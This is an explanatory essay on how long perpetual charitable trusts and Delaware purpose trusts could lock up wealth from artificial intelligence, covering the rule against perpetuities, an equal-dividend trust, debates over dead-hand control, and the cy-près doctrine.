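# Legal durability of perpetual charitable trusts and courts' power to rewrite them

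## What a charitable trust is and why it may last for ever

In a charitable trust, a person or body holds property for a purpose that the law recognises as benefiting the public, such as relieving poverty or running a school. Charitable trusts are part of the common law, the legal tradition that began in England and spread to the United States, Canada, Australia and many other countries. In that tradition, most private arrangements that tie up property must settle on a final owner within a limited time, but a charitable trust may last for ever. People have used charitable trusts for centuries to commit wealth to a public purpose beyond their own lives, and a founder or company could use one for gains from artificial intelligence (AI).

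A charitable trust may last for ever, but courts, legislatures, founders and attorneys general (the chief legal officers who enforce charitable trusts for the public) have all altered such trusts, sometimes against the plain words of the founding document. Whether a trust holding wealth from AI could resist such changes depends on how far their powers go and whether the trust is charitable at all. It is doubtful that a trust making an equal payment to everyone, one of the simplest ideas for sharing AI wealth, would count as charitable.

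### The parts of a trust

The settlor is the person or company that creates a trust and puts property into it. The trustee holds that property and must use it as the trust's terms require. The terms are usually in a deed (a formal signed document) or a will. In a private trust, they name or describe beneficiaries, people who are entitled to benefit from the property and can sue the trustee to enforce that right. A charitable trust has a public purpose instead.

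The High Court described one such trust in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors* (2020). Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in the London bank Baring Brothers, wanted to help pay off Britain's National Debt. He anonymously gave cash and securities worth almost £500,000, and a deed of January 1928 made Barings the trustee. Barings had to invest the money and add the income to the fund until it was large enough, alone or with other funds, to clear the debt. The benefit was meant for the nation, and no individual owned it. When the fund's future came before the court about 90 years later, the Attorney General brought the claim.

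Some settlors keep a power to cancel the trust and take the property back. If the settlor has no such power, the trust is irrevocable. The settlor of an irrevocable trust may still hold other powers under the deed, such as a power to choose the trustees. Irrevocability also does not stop a court from replacing a charitable purpose that has failed (cy-près) or changing how the trustee runs the trust (deviation).

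A trust needs more than a kind purpose to be charitable. The Restatement of the Law of Trusts, an American summary of case law that judges often follow, lists the charitable purposes as the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, governmental or municipal purposes, and other purposes that benefit the community. The Supreme Court of Virginia quoted that list in *Shenandoah Valley National Bank of Winchester v. Taylor* (1951) and also stated that the gift must benefit an indefinite number of people. If the settlor chose each recipient individually, the trust is private, however needy the recipients are. The court accepted that judges should read a doubtful gift generously and uphold it as charitable if the words allow. The distinction matters because a private trust must satisfy a rule that does not apply to charitable trusts.

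### The rule against perpetuities

The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future a person can control who owns property. Under the common-law version, when a settlor creates an interest in property, it must be certain that the interest will either vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone then alive. An interest vests when it belongs to a known person and no longer depends on an uncertain event.

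Suppose a woman leaves her shares by will "to the first of my descendants to become a judge". When she dies, her only living descendant is a son who is not a judge. He might have a daughter two years later, and he and everyone else who was alive when his mother died might die the year after that. The daughter might then become a judge at 50, about 49 years after the last of those deaths and far outside the 21 years allowed. Under the classic rule, this possibility, however unlikely, makes the gift void from the day the woman dies, even if her son becomes a judge the following week.

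*Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008), an article in a Canadian journal on philanthropy, treats the rule as a limit on property owners' freedom to give on whatever terms they like. Judges have applied it with little sympathy for the giver. They first work out what a will means as though the rule did not exist. The rule is then "to be remorselessly applied", in the words of a treatise that the Supreme Court of Virginia adopted.

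Strictly, the rule against perpetuities limits the time within which interests must vest, not the length of a trust. In practice it also limits the length of a family trust, because a trust that keeps passing income to each new generation always contains interests for people not yet born. The settlor therefore has to provide for the property to reach final owners in time. England has since replaced the calculation based on lives with a fixed period, which the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* sets at 125 years whatever the deed provides.

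### Why charities are exempt, and how far

The literature repeatedly gives two reasons why charitable trusts are exempt from the rule against perpetuities. The first is that the public continues to benefit from them. *Charitable Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities*, from Church Law & Tax, reports that a federal appeals court, applying Arkansas law, reinstated a trust that a lower court had struck down. The appeals court reasoned that charitable trusts may be permanent because they serve "objects of permanent interest and benefit to the public". The second reason is that the exemption encourages giving. In *Beyond Donor Intent*, Magallanes describes the right to fix the use of a gift indefinitely as something the law offers donors in return for giving at all. Magallanes also stresses the drawback that no donor can foresee what a society will need long after the gift. These reasons explain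 why the law lets a charitable trust continue, but not what should happen when its purpose is no longer useful.

The exemption covers a transfer from one charity to another. A deed might give money to a school for as long as it teaches Latin, and then to a hospital. Lawyers call the second part a gift over, a clause that sends the property elsewhere if a stated event happens. If the school dropped Latin 300 years later, the hospital's claim would still be valid. The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of clause in *Jones v. Habersham*, a case about gifts to charities in Georgia.

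The result would be different if the deed sent the money from the school to the settlor's descendants. LawShelf's *Limitations on Charitable Trusts* explains that a shift from charity to a private person counts as a private interest, so it is invalid if it might vest after the period ends. Until the event happens, nobody can tell which descendants will own the property, and the rule exists to prevent that long uncertainty. The same objection applies when a settlor gives property to private people first and then to charity on some remote event.

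A donor can safely give property to charity now and delay its use, but a gift that itself depends on an event that may never happen risks being void. English judges made this distinction in *Chamberlayne v Brockett* (1872), which the High Court of Justice applied to Farrer's fund. In *Chamberlayne*, a woman had left most of her estate to build almshouses (housing for the poor) as soon as anyone gave land for them. The trial judge held the gift void because land might not become available for an indefinite time. The appeal judges reversed that ruling, holding that she had given the money to charity at once and only the spending had to wait. Property that has passed to charity in this way is "taken entirely out of the scope of the law of remoteness".

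Other donors' gifts have failed because they were conditional. One left £100 a year to a volunteer regiment "on the appointment of the next lieutenant-colonel", and in 1894 a judge held that gift void because the appointment might come too late. In 1950 another judge struck down a gift of money to train a priest once a candidate came forward from a particular church. The descendants of Farrer's family argued that his gift was also conditional, since the fund might never grow large enough to clear the debt. The judge disagreed. Lawyers for the Attorney General had pointed out that the deed used "until", "from" and "then", which are words of timing, and never made the gift depend on an "if". That difference could matter a great deal for AI. Under the common-law rule, a company could validly put its shares in trust for charity today, to be spent once its technology had matured, but a gift that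 took effect only if the company one day built a sufficiently powerful system might be void.

### Private trusts that also last, and limits on saving

Charitable trusts are no longer the only trusts that can last for ever. Many American states now let private trusts last for hundreds of years or without limit, largely so that rich families can keep wealth in trust across generations. Under the Delaware Code chapter *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*, for example, no perpetuities rule can void an interest in personal property held in trust. Personal property is roughly everything except land and buildings, so it includes company shares.

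A private Delaware trust can hold land for only 110 years, after which the trustee must distribute it. Trusts for charitable organisations are exempt from that limit too. Private trusts can easily avoid it by holding land through a company, because an interest in a company counts as personal property even if the company owns nothing but land. For example, a private trust could keep a data centre indefinitely by owning the company that owns it.

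How long a trust may save its income is a separate question from how long it may exist. It matters to a settlor who wants the trustee to invest for decades before spending anything, perhaps because the need the fund is meant to meet has not arisen yet. According to the explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, a charitable trust in England and Wales may save income for at most 21 years, unless its deed allows saving until the settlor's death.

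American law is looser about letting charities accumulate income. In 1899 the Circuit Court of Appeals, Second Circuit, in *Duggan et al. v. Slocum*, upheld a will that let trustees save income for ten years or more at their own discretion. The judges reasoned that the whole fund belonged to charity unconditionally and no private person took anything in the meantime. The Delaware Code now sets no limit on accumulation. In England, Farrer's plan to let a fund grow until it could pay off a national debt would have been open to legal challenge, so Parliament passed an Act in 1927 with that gift in mind. Members considered limiting the accumulation to 100 years, but instead gave the Treasury three months to refuse any such gift.

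### Trust, nonprofit corporation and purpose trust

People often speak of AI wealth "in trust for humanity" without meaning a charitable trust in the legal sense. The best-known AI companies with public-benefit structures have used other legal forms.

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person that owns its assets. Its directors run it under a charter and bylaws instead of a deed. OpenAI began as one. Later English judges have cited the Privy Council's *Latimer and Others v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2004) for the point that an incorporated charity does not, strictly, hold its assets on trust. (The Privy Council is a London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries.) Like a charitable trust, a charitable corporation must keep to its purposes and answers to an attorney general. But its directors can ordinarily amend its governing documents by a vote, subject to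 any approvals the law or the documents require. Trustees have no such general power over a deed unless the settlor gave it to them.

A purpose trust serves a stated aim that need not be charitable. Under the traditional common law, courts refused to uphold most such trusts, because nobody had the right to enforce a trust with neither beneficiaries nor a charitable purpose. Delaware and some other states have solved this problem by statute, and Anthropic used a Delaware purpose trust for the body that elects part of its board.

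The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025, sets out the current version. It allows any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain. The deed can appoint an "enforcer", a person with the right to make the trustee comply, and can make that right exclusive. If no enforcer is able and willing to act, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears trust and company disputes, may appoint one. A member of the public with only a general interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer unless the deed provides otherwise.

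These features can both help and hinder anyone who wants a purpose to stay fixed. A Delaware purpose trust that holds shares can be perpetual, but the 2025 Act also allows such a trust to be changed by private agreement, without any beneficiary's consent, if it has no identifiable beneficiaries. If enforcers are in office, each of them must agree or at least not object. How secure the purpose is then depends on who the enforcers are and whether the deed has switched off the default rules. The Act applies to trusts "whenever created", so the new defaults also apply to deeds written under the earlier law.

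### An equal AI dividend for everyone

Suppose an AI company places a large block of its shares in a trust and directs the trustee to divide the dividends equally each year among all the inhabitants of a country. An American court might well hold that the trust is not charitable, even though many people would readily call such a public-spirited plan charitable.

The closest precedent is a small trust created by the will of Charles B. Henry of Winchester, Virginia, who died in April 1949 and left an estate of $86,000 to a bank as trustee. Twice a year, on the last school day before Easter and before Christmas, the bank was to split the income equally among all the children in the first three grades of the John Kerr School. The school had 458 pupils. At a return of 4%, each would have received less than four dollars each time. Henry also specified in his will that the children were to use the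 money for their education. He had no children or near relatives, and a more distant relative sued to have the trust declared void.

The Supreme Court of Virginia found for the relatives. It did not accept that the trust's purpose was educational, because the trustee had no duty or control over the money after handing it over, and children given cash at the start of the Christmas holidays would not spend it on schooling. Henry's lawyers also argued that the payments would benefit the community by spreading happiness. The judges answered that a trust to pay every member of some section of the public, regardless of need, is "a mere benevolence", which is generous but private.

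The judges drew the boundary by comparing older cases. They found that courts had upheld gifts that did no more than make people richer only if the recipients were poor. A Nebraska court had upheld Christmas money for needy servant girls and for the widows and orphans of fishermen, because the trustees could choose those who needed it. An English court had upheld an annual outing for schoolchildren, because the trustee organised it and the children might learn something. But courts had rejected Christmas presents for Sunday school pupils in New Jersey and a pennyworth of sweets each year for every child in an English parish.

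A settlor who sets up a trust to pay an AI dividend would be taking a real risk that a court would not consider it charitable. The settlor could argue that the scale changes the nature of the gift, because regular payments large enough to live on would have social effects that Henry's few dollars at Christmas could never have had. But the Supreme Court of Virginia also relied on a similar example in the Restatement, in which a settlor gives a large sum in trust to pay a fixed amount each year to every inhabitant of a city, "whether rich or poor". According to the Restatement, that trust is not charitable, because a benefit to each inhabitant does not by itself promote the interest of the community as a whole. A bigger fund does not obviously answer that objection. However, the Virginia decision dates from 1951 and does not bind other states, and a judge today might be more willing to see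 a social purpose in a universal payment.

If the dividend trust is private, the rule against perpetuities applies. The payments have no end date, so some will go to people not yet born, long after everyone now living has died. Under the common-law rule those interests are void. In Henry's case the whole trust failed, and the estate went to his next of kin. Virginia's cy-près statute could not save his plan. It allowed a court to repair a charitable gift with a vague purpose, and the judges refused to use it to turn a private gift into a charitable one. If an AI dividend trust failed, the property would normally return to the settlor or the settlor's heirs, which would give them a strong financial reason to challenge the trust.

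Another line of cases, mostly English, appears to support the opposite view. In *Goodman v Mayor of Saltash* (1882) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a right for the freemen of a borough to fish, and treated it as just as valid a charitable gift as one to all the inhabitants. In *In re Smith* (1932) a court upheld a gift "unto my country England". Both sides in the National Debt case in the High Court agreed that helping to pay off the debt is a charitable purpose, although it benefits rich and poor taxpayers alike. So a gift to a whole nation can be charitable.

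These cases do not support a right for each inhabitant to an equal share of the money. The judges in *In re Smith* upheld the gift to England by reading it as a gift for charitable purposes only. Under the principle in *Attorney General v Webster* (1875), a trust for a shifting group, such as the inhabitants of a place, takes effect as a charitable trust or not at all. The parties in *Gibbs v Harding* (2007) still accepted that principle. It limits the trustee to charitable spending and gives the inhabitants no personal claim.

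The freemen of the old borough of Huntingdon had for centuries shared the use of common land and the income from it. By the early 1990s few freemen were left and the income had grown, so each was receiving more than the regulator thought proper for charitable money. The Independent's *Trusts to benefit whole borough* (1993) reports that the freemen claimed the whole income in equal shares and that Mr Justice Morritt rejected the claim. He held that the trusts were valid as charities for the town, and ordered a scheme to open them to all of Huntingdon's inhabitants. The freemen were arguing for a small-scale version of the AI dividend, and they lost even under the line of cases most favourable to gifts to a community.

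The two lines therefore conflict less than they seem to. A trust "for the people of this country" can be charitable, and so can a trust that makes payments to those in need. A trust to pay "an equal sum to each person in this country" probably is not charitable under either English or American law.

A settlor determined to pay everyone equally might use a purpose trust in Delaware, where the perpetuities problem does not arise for a trust that holds shares. Under the Delaware General Assembly's 2025 Act, a person does not become a beneficiary merely by receiving money from the trust in furtherance of its purpose, so a deed could declare the purpose of spreading the gains from AI and treat the payments as the means. The Act's text does not settle whether a court would accept this or decide that a trust whose only activity is paying people is a trust for those people, despite the deed's wording.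 Even if the plan worked, the trust would not be charitable. It would depend on the enforcers named in the deed, and no attorney general would have a duty to defend it for the public.

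## Three views of how far founders can and should bind the future

Even if a settlor finds a legal form that can last forever, people will later want to change the terms. Writers disagree about whether they should succeed. Defenders of donor intent (the purposes and conditions that a giver had in mind) believe that society has promised to honor founders' wishes and should keep that promise. Critics of dead-hand control (control of property by the wishes of the dead) believe that no generation may dictate to later ones in this way. A third view, based more on history than on what founders deserve, is that an endowment (a fund given to support a purpose permanently) lasts only while the people with political power allow it.

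### A bargain between founders and the public

The law professor Rob Atkinson set out the usual defence of perpetual control in 1993, in a passage that Eason quotes in *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts* (2010). On this account, donors could have left their wealth to private individuals, so society grants them lasting control in exchange for devoting that wealth to purposes that courts accept as useful to the public. A court that drops a donor's conditions after the donor's death therefore lets the public keep the money without honouring its side of the exchange.

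The bargain also has to look reliable to prospective donors. If they see courts setting aside the conditions of earlier gifts, they may give less or leave more to their families. Even some reformers take this risk seriously. Magallanes wants judges to ask what change would be reasonable instead of guessing what a dead donor would have preferred, but would still have them consider whether the change might deter future gifts.

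Defenders of donor intent also value the variety that private giving brings. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, wanted her charitable trust to spend its billions on the welfare of dogs, and many people thought this absurd. Leslie Lenkowsky, a professor of philanthropic studies, defended her in print. He suggested that Helmsley may have seen animal welfare as a neglected cause, and argued that philanthropy lets people act on unusual views "regardless of what others may think". If a court or legislature could move the money to whatever most people preferred, private giving would add little to what governments already do.

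Critics of this view dispute the terms of the bargain. *Limiting Dead Hand Control of Charitable Trusts*, by the law professor Alex Johnson, also describes a contract between the settlor and the public. In a passage that Eason quotes, Johnson says the trust receives perpetual life in exchange for the public's right to modify it. Donors never actually signed either contract, so the metaphor gives no basis for choosing between the two versions.

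The public also pays for these gifts through the tax system. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, notes that American donors can deduct their gifts from both income and estate taxes, and that philanthropic institutions pay no tax on their investment earnings. Those institutions control more than a trillion dollars. The tax relief grows more valuable the longer they leave the money unspent, so today's taxpayers help pay for benefits that may go to someone else much later. A defender of donors can answer that the tax relief was part of the terms under which they gave, and that a legislature unhappy with those terms should change them only for new gifts.

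Atkinson does not defend donor control, although others often borrow that summary of the bargain. *Reforming Cy Pres Reform* (1993) argued that each attempt to make charitable trusts more flexible had strengthened either the dead donor or the state. Atkinson proposed leaving the use of the property to the trustees, and argued that legal enforcement of donors' wishes matters less than reformers had assumed. By 2008 the many calls for reform had gone almost unheeded, so *The Low Road to Cy Pres Reform* recommended ways for charities to escape old conditions case by case under existing law. Eason describes the boldest of these, in which the trustees make the change without asking a court.

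American giving partly supports Atkinson's belief that charity can do without strict enforcement. Eason cites an estimate by the law professor Evelyn Brody, based on tax data, that about 78% of American charities, excluding churches and private foundations, are corporations and only 2% are charitable trusts. Most donors therefore give to organizations whose directors have more freedom than trustees. The figures do not show that donors are indifferent to control, because donors can also attach binding conditions to gifts to corporations.

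There is little direct evidence on whether broken promises reduce giving. According to a review in The Spectator, the English lawyer Arthur Hobhouse argued in 1880 that the Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. This shows that giving can recover from even a violent breach, but the breach may still have done harm, since nobody knows how much people would have given without it. A donor is also likely to care far more about what happens to a gift in ten years than in two hundred. The fear of deterring gifts is therefore a better argument for protecting a founder's terms for some decades than for ever.

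Some defenders of donor intent have lost faith in perpetual funds because they distrust the people who will run them. In *Protecting Your Legacy*, Florino and Bass (2022) collect donors' "horror stories" and urge donors to protect their principles through governance rules and careful choice of staff. A writer in Philanthropy Daily goes further and advises donors to spend everything during their lives or within 25 years of their deaths. The writer's model is the Olin Foundation, which typically gave away 18 to 20% of its endowment each year. That endowment peaked at $118 million. American law requires most private foundations to pay out only about 5% a year, so a foundation paying the minimum would have needed about four times the endowment to match Olin's grants.

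Others on the same side would rather fight for control of foundations than limit how long they last. Michael Joyce, who ran a large conservative foundation, argues in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* that donors' allies can use legal, cultural and political pressure to keep foundations close to their original missions.

One can also favour perpetual foundations because they drift from their founders' aims. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* praises the Ford, Rockefeller and Kellogg foundations for moving towards more liberal causes, and recommends broad missions that let later boards adapt. Such a foundation keeps its money and name for centuries but gradually stops following its founder's opinions. An AI company that wants its wealth to serve the public for ever would have to decide whether that counts as success.

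### The case for waiting

Patient philanthropy provides a newer reason to want a trust that lasts. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell asks how donors should divide their money between funding projects now and investing for later ones. The answer depends partly on what other donors do. Suppose two people fund the same research institute, and one values a benefit less merely because it comes later, while the other values a benefit in 2126 as much as the same benefit today. If the patient donor pays the institute's bills this year, the impatient one may spend less on it. The patient donor may therefore do better to invest until the impatient donor's money runs out, and only then start paying.

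Investment growth and better knowledge strengthen the case for waiting to give. In the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell argues that these gains outweigh the risk of financial loss or a change in society's values. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation grows to about 131 times its original size in a century, and by then its trustees will also know which problems turned out to matter.

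A donor can't count on all of that growth because the fund may be lost, so the case for a patient trust depends heavily on how often long-lived funds fail. If a fund earns a return *r* each year and has a chance *p* each year of being lost entirely, its expected size after *T* years is [(1 + *r*)(1 − *p*)]^*T* times the starting amount. With a 5% return and a 1% yearly risk of loss, the expected size after a century is about 48 times the original. But that average combines a 37% chance of having 131 times the money with a 63% chance of having nothing. If the yearly risk is 5%, the expected size falls to about 0.8 times the original, and the donor would have done better to spend the money at once.

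Yarrow Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) criticises investing money to give later from the point of view of the intended beneficiaries. A donor with $10 billion could give it all to poor people today. The recipients would be free to invest it in a stock index fund, and at 7% a year they would collectively have $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, a donor who invests it for them is overruling their judgement about their own lives. This objection is strong for cash payments but much weaker when the money is meant for something no recipient could buy today, such as a response to a danger that does not exist yet.

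Patient philanthropy also supports only part of what donor-intent writers want. On this view, waiting is worthwhile because future trustees will know more than the founder, so the deed should protect the money but let the trustees choose how to spend it. A founder who saves for a century but fixes exactly what the money must buy loses much of the benefit of waiting. The law may also stop a charity from accumulating income for that long, as with the 21-year limit in England.

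### The case against rule by the dead

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot questioned founders' foresight in a 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, translated in *Encyclopedic Liberty*. Turgot, then a young official who later ran the royal finances, described a founder as someone who wants the effect of their will to endure for ever, and doubted that anyone is wise enough for that. He argued that even a kind purpose can do harm. His example was homes for "repentant women" that required proof of a debauched life for admission. He also blamed the free food at Spanish and Italian convents for increasing the poverty it was meant to relieve.

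Turgot argued that even a good purpose would decay, because founders cannot pass their zeal on to the people they employ. Hospital staff, for example, soon grow used to the groans that fill visitors with horror and pity. A founder can appoint inspectors, but they will also become lazy or share in the profits of abuse, and would then need inspectors of their own. Today's defenders of donor intent share this distrust of later staff but draw a different lesson from it.

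A foundation can be ruined when money loses its value. Turgot calculated that a French pound had once been worth twelve ounces of silver and by his time was worth less than one seventy-third of that, while silver from the Americas had cut what each ounce could buy to a third. Together, these changes left a fixed yearly payment with less than one two-hundredth of its original buying power. The foundation usually survived, but in a distorted form. For example, a hospital short of income would remove sickbeds but keep paying its chaplains.

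Turgot thought a foundation that escaped all these troubles would be harmful because it did not change. Europe still had many leper hospitals long after leprosy had become rare. People who lived off such institutions defended them, and governments were slow to act. Turgot concluded that the state had an undoubted right to redirect or abolish old foundations, since public usefulness was the supreme law. He preferred voluntary associations, whose members would stop paying once a need had passed.

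The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a similar case in an 1833 essay on the property of the Church of England. By 1869, he thought the argument was won and that reformers were going too far. In "Endowments", reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, he still called it a superstition that someone who owned land five hundred years ago could fix its use for as long as the nation lasted. But he now also opposed Joshua Fitch, a school inspector who wanted to ban gifts for public purposes unless they went through a publicly accountable body. Mill replied that the same reasoning would justify forbidding a living person to open a school, and would give whoever held a majority in Parliament control of education and charity.

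Mill proposed a time limit. The state should respect a founder's terms for as long as a person can reasonably foresee, which he put at perhaps fifty or a hundred years. A new idea needs time for a fair trial, and if it is good, it may have become common practice by then. Afterwards the state could change the purpose as it liked, provided the new purpose was also permanent, a condition meant to keep governments short of cash from being tempted to take the money for current expenses. Before the limit, the state should intervene only to prevent "a clear and positive public mischief", such as handing out money to the poor of a place without distinction, which Mill thought could demoralise a whole neighbourhood. Even then, the state should keep to the founder's general aim, for example by spending the money on a school for the intended recipients' children.

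Mill's defence of unpopular causes is very close to Lenkowsky's, although critics of dead-hand control usually claim Mill as an ally. In the 1860s, newspapers mocked a man who had left money for a hospital for sick animals. Mill argued that the hospital would benefit both animals and medical science, and that the mockery showed what would happen if donors could give only to causes the majority liked.

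Hobhouse turned the criticism into a programme for English charities. His addresses in *The dead hand* (1880) include one on founders' legal authority and another on adjusting endowments to the needs of the times. Victorian reformers also had to decide who should make the adjustments, and a reformer could agree entirely with Turgot but still worry about giving ministers that power. Mealing recounts in *The British Charity Commission and the Cy-pres Doctrine, 1853-94* that an early bill for a charity commission failed after opponents objected to giving judicial powers to an executive body. The commission that Parliament created in 1853 had only limited powers, some of which it shared with the courts.

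American lawyers later restated the argument in terms of property law. Susan Gary's *Restricted Charitable Gifts* (2018) cites "The Dead Hand Achieves Immortality", a 1955 lecture by the property law scholar Lewis Simes. Simes defended the rule against perpetuities as a fair balance between what one generation wants to do with its property and what later generations will want to do with it. Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule, so they need another way to strike that balance. Johnson argues that courts should do this by applying cy-près more widely, and gives the example of a Hawaiian trust that Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop created by will more than a century earlier.

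Richard Posner, an American judge who applied economics to law, argued in *Economic Analysis of Law* that changing a donor's terms can be consistent with the donor's wishes. Sensible donors know they cannot foresee the future, he reasoned, so a court can presume that they accept in advance some power to alter their terms when events defeat the gift's purpose. This is a reasonable guess about many donors, but not all. Eason lists four motives for attaching conditions to a gift, and two of them are to make the donor's own view of public policy permanent and to enjoy the power that the law offers. A donor with those motives may want the deed followed exactly as written. Posner also doubted that perpetual foundations deserve much trust, because they answer to no customers, investors or voters.

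The law professor Ray Madoff carries the criticism furthest. In *Immortality and the Law* (2010), she argues that American law's deference to the dead "imposes significant costs on living individuals". According to Philanthropy Roundtable's hostile review, *You Can’t Take It With You*, she seems to want to abolish perpetual charitable trusts and corporations. The reviewer calls her outlook "statist", and that objection points to the best reply from defenders of endowments.

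The reply is that the dead hold no power, and the dispute is always between groups of living people. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog essay on Mill and the political scientist Rob Reich, observes that Mill's real opponents in 1833 were living clergymen who used church income to resist reforms he supported. A state that can redirect old endowments can do the same to any nonprofit body, and the essay asks whether politicians should be able to take Harvard's endowment and use it for whatever the ruling party prefers. Turgot's argument about foresight applies to ministers as well as founders. But critics can accept all of this and still ask why a fund's current, unelected trustees should have the power instead.

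A founder's limited foresight also does not by itself show that endowments should end. It may show only that founders should describe their purposes broadly. The same essay mentions Bridge House Estates, a fund founded in 1282 to maintain London's bridges. It still maintains them and, through cy-près, now also supports other projects in London. Its history shows that a purpose can widen over centuries while the original task continues, though a single survivor is weak evidence of what usually happened to medieval endowments.

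### Endowments that last while rulers allow it

Turgot wanted governments to be free to suppress old foundations, and France did so little more than thirty years after his article. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes endowments that had lasted through centuries of monarchy. They consisted mostly of rights to income from land, which their founders had meant to pass unchanged from one generation to the next. No clause in a deed could have saved them, because the same people who would have had to enforce it were taking the property.

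In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), the economist Timur Kuran explains how an endowment can hold off such people for a time. He studies the waqf, an endowment under Islamic law. An owner permanently dedicated property, usually land or buildings, and its income paid for a purpose such as a mosque, school or fountain. A caretaker ran the waqf according to its deed, and a religious judge supervised the caretaker.

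Kuran starts from the insecurity of private wealth in the premodern Middle East, where rulers could tax or seize it with few restraints. Property in a waqf was sacred, so a ruler who took it risked looking impious and losing support. A rich official could therefore shelter wealth by founding a waqf. The founder could serve as its first caretaker, draw a salary, give relatives paid posts and choose a successor. Rulers tolerated this because the waqf supplied services they would otherwise have had to provide or do without. For Kuran, too, the arrangement was a bargain, but one between property owners and rulers that held only as long as both sides gained from it.

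This protection made waqfs hard to adapt, because the law made the commitment believable by binding the caretaker closely to the founder's instructions. A caretaker who saw a better use for the income often had no authority to adopt it, and it was hard to combine several small waqfs into one large enough for a new task. Kuran argues that large amounts of property therefore stayed tied to old uses as economies changed, and that the system came to slow development. Judges found some ways around the deeds, such as exchanging worn-out property or granting long leases. Modernising states eventually took over much of the property, and could present the takeover as a way to end waste.

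On this account, founders face a trade-off between protecting a trust and keeping it adaptable. A power that lets a friendly judge modernise a trust can also let a hostile government empty it. If the deed gives nobody that power, the trust is safer from interference at first, but it may become so useless that few people object when a government seizes it. Defenders of donor intent tend to underrate the danger of a trust becoming useless, while critics who trust the state to redirect old funds wisely tend to underrate the danger of a hostile government.

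Those who put more faith in law can reply that the political argument fits any outcome, since it attributes both a trust's survival and its fall to what rulers allow. The argument is useful only when it identifies what deters rulers from seizing a trust, as Kuran does with religion and public services. An independent court is another deterrent. A government that respects its courts may leave a trust's money alone even when it badly wants it, which is more protection than the owners in Kuran's account had for wealth outside a waqf. Political permission can also last for many generations, which may be enough for a founder whose purpose needs only eighty years.

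### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to five points on which law and history provide evidence.

- How bad things must be before a court changes a purpose. Defenders of donor intent want proof that the purpose has truly failed. Many critics would let a judge act when the money could do far more good elsewhere, which was the issue in the fight over the Buck fund in California.
- Whether the public enforcer protects the founder's terms or redirects the money. An attorney general may see the public's interest in either course. Atkinson would rather leave the choice to trustees.
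- Whether founders keep a way out. Both the bargain with the public and the complaint about the dead hand assume that the founder has let go. A living founder who can choose the trustees or amend the deed may undo the gift before any court or legislature becomes involved.
- What a legislature may do. Turgot recognised no founder's right against the state. Mill would make the state wait for decades and then keep the money for a permanent purpose. Kuran's history suggests asking what would happen to a government that ignored such limits.
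- How long endowments have lasted. Patient philanthropy pays only if the yearly risk of loss is low, and the political view predicts that losses will come in waves, when regimes change. Famous survivors such as Bridge House Estates cannot settle the question, because the funds that failed early are much easier to forget.

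## The legal tests a court applies before it changes a trust

A court cannot redirect a charitable trust's money merely because a judge thinks it could do more good elsewhere. Courts apply a stricter test for replacing a failed purpose (cy-près) than for changing how the trustee carries out a purpose that still works (deviation).

### The traditional cy-près test

Cy pres is short for a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, sets out the traditional American conditions for applying it. The trust must be charitable, its purpose must be illegal, impossible or impracticable, and the settlor must have had a general charitable intention, meaning a wish to help a broader cause than the one the deed names. If these conditions are met, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one.

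Some requests to change a trust fail immediately because the trust has no charitable purpose. CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a legal casebook, includes a Texas dispute over a will that left a fund for the public to share. The will called for Congress to write the rules and said nobody could be denied a share for being rich. The state's attorney general asked for cy-près, but the appeals court held that cy-près did not apply because the gift was not charitable.

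A trust's purpose need not be literally impossible before a court changes it. Elizabeth I founded a hospital for forty lepers, but by the time its case reached the English courts, leprosy had almost vanished and only three members remained. The judge approved a general infirmary that would give lepers priority. *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), a leading American judgment on cy-près from Massachusetts, relies on that case, but it also bars courts from changing a donor's express directions for reasons of "policy or convenience" if trustees can still follow them.

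Few deeds make clear whether the settlor had a general intention. According to Magallanes, judges infer it from the wording, the intended length of the gift, the kind of organisation that receives it, any clause returning the property, and outside evidence. One English donor left money to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, a periodical published by an animal protection association, which had stopped appearing before he made his will. The judge decided that the donor had meant to support the periodical itself and not its principles, so the gift failed. The judge added that he would have saved the gift for charity if the periodical had still been running when the will was made.

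If a court finds no general charitable intention, the property traditionally goes back to the settlor or the settlor's estate, so heirs tend to argue that the settlor cared only about one narrow purpose. They have a better chance when the gift never took effect than when a charity has already received the property.

Choosing a substitute purpose can take as much argument as proving that the original one failed. In 1723 Thomas Betton left a fund to a London guild, the Ironmongers' Company, with half the income to free British slaves in Turkey or Barbary (the North African coast). The rest was for Church of England schools in London and for needy members of the guild and their families. He expressly forbade any other use. For a century the trustees found few slaves to free, and the money accumulated. One judge approved spending it on the will's other two causes. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham,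 overturned that plan and chose schools throughout England and Wales, because Betton had not confined the gift for freeing slaves to London.

Lady Mico left £1,000 in 1670 to free "poor slaves", without naming a country. The fund had grown a hundredfold by 1827. After Parliament abolished slavery in the British colonies, the court put the money into schools for the people just freed there. Cottenham explained that Betton's very similar gift could not be used the same way, because Betton had specified Turkey and Barbary.

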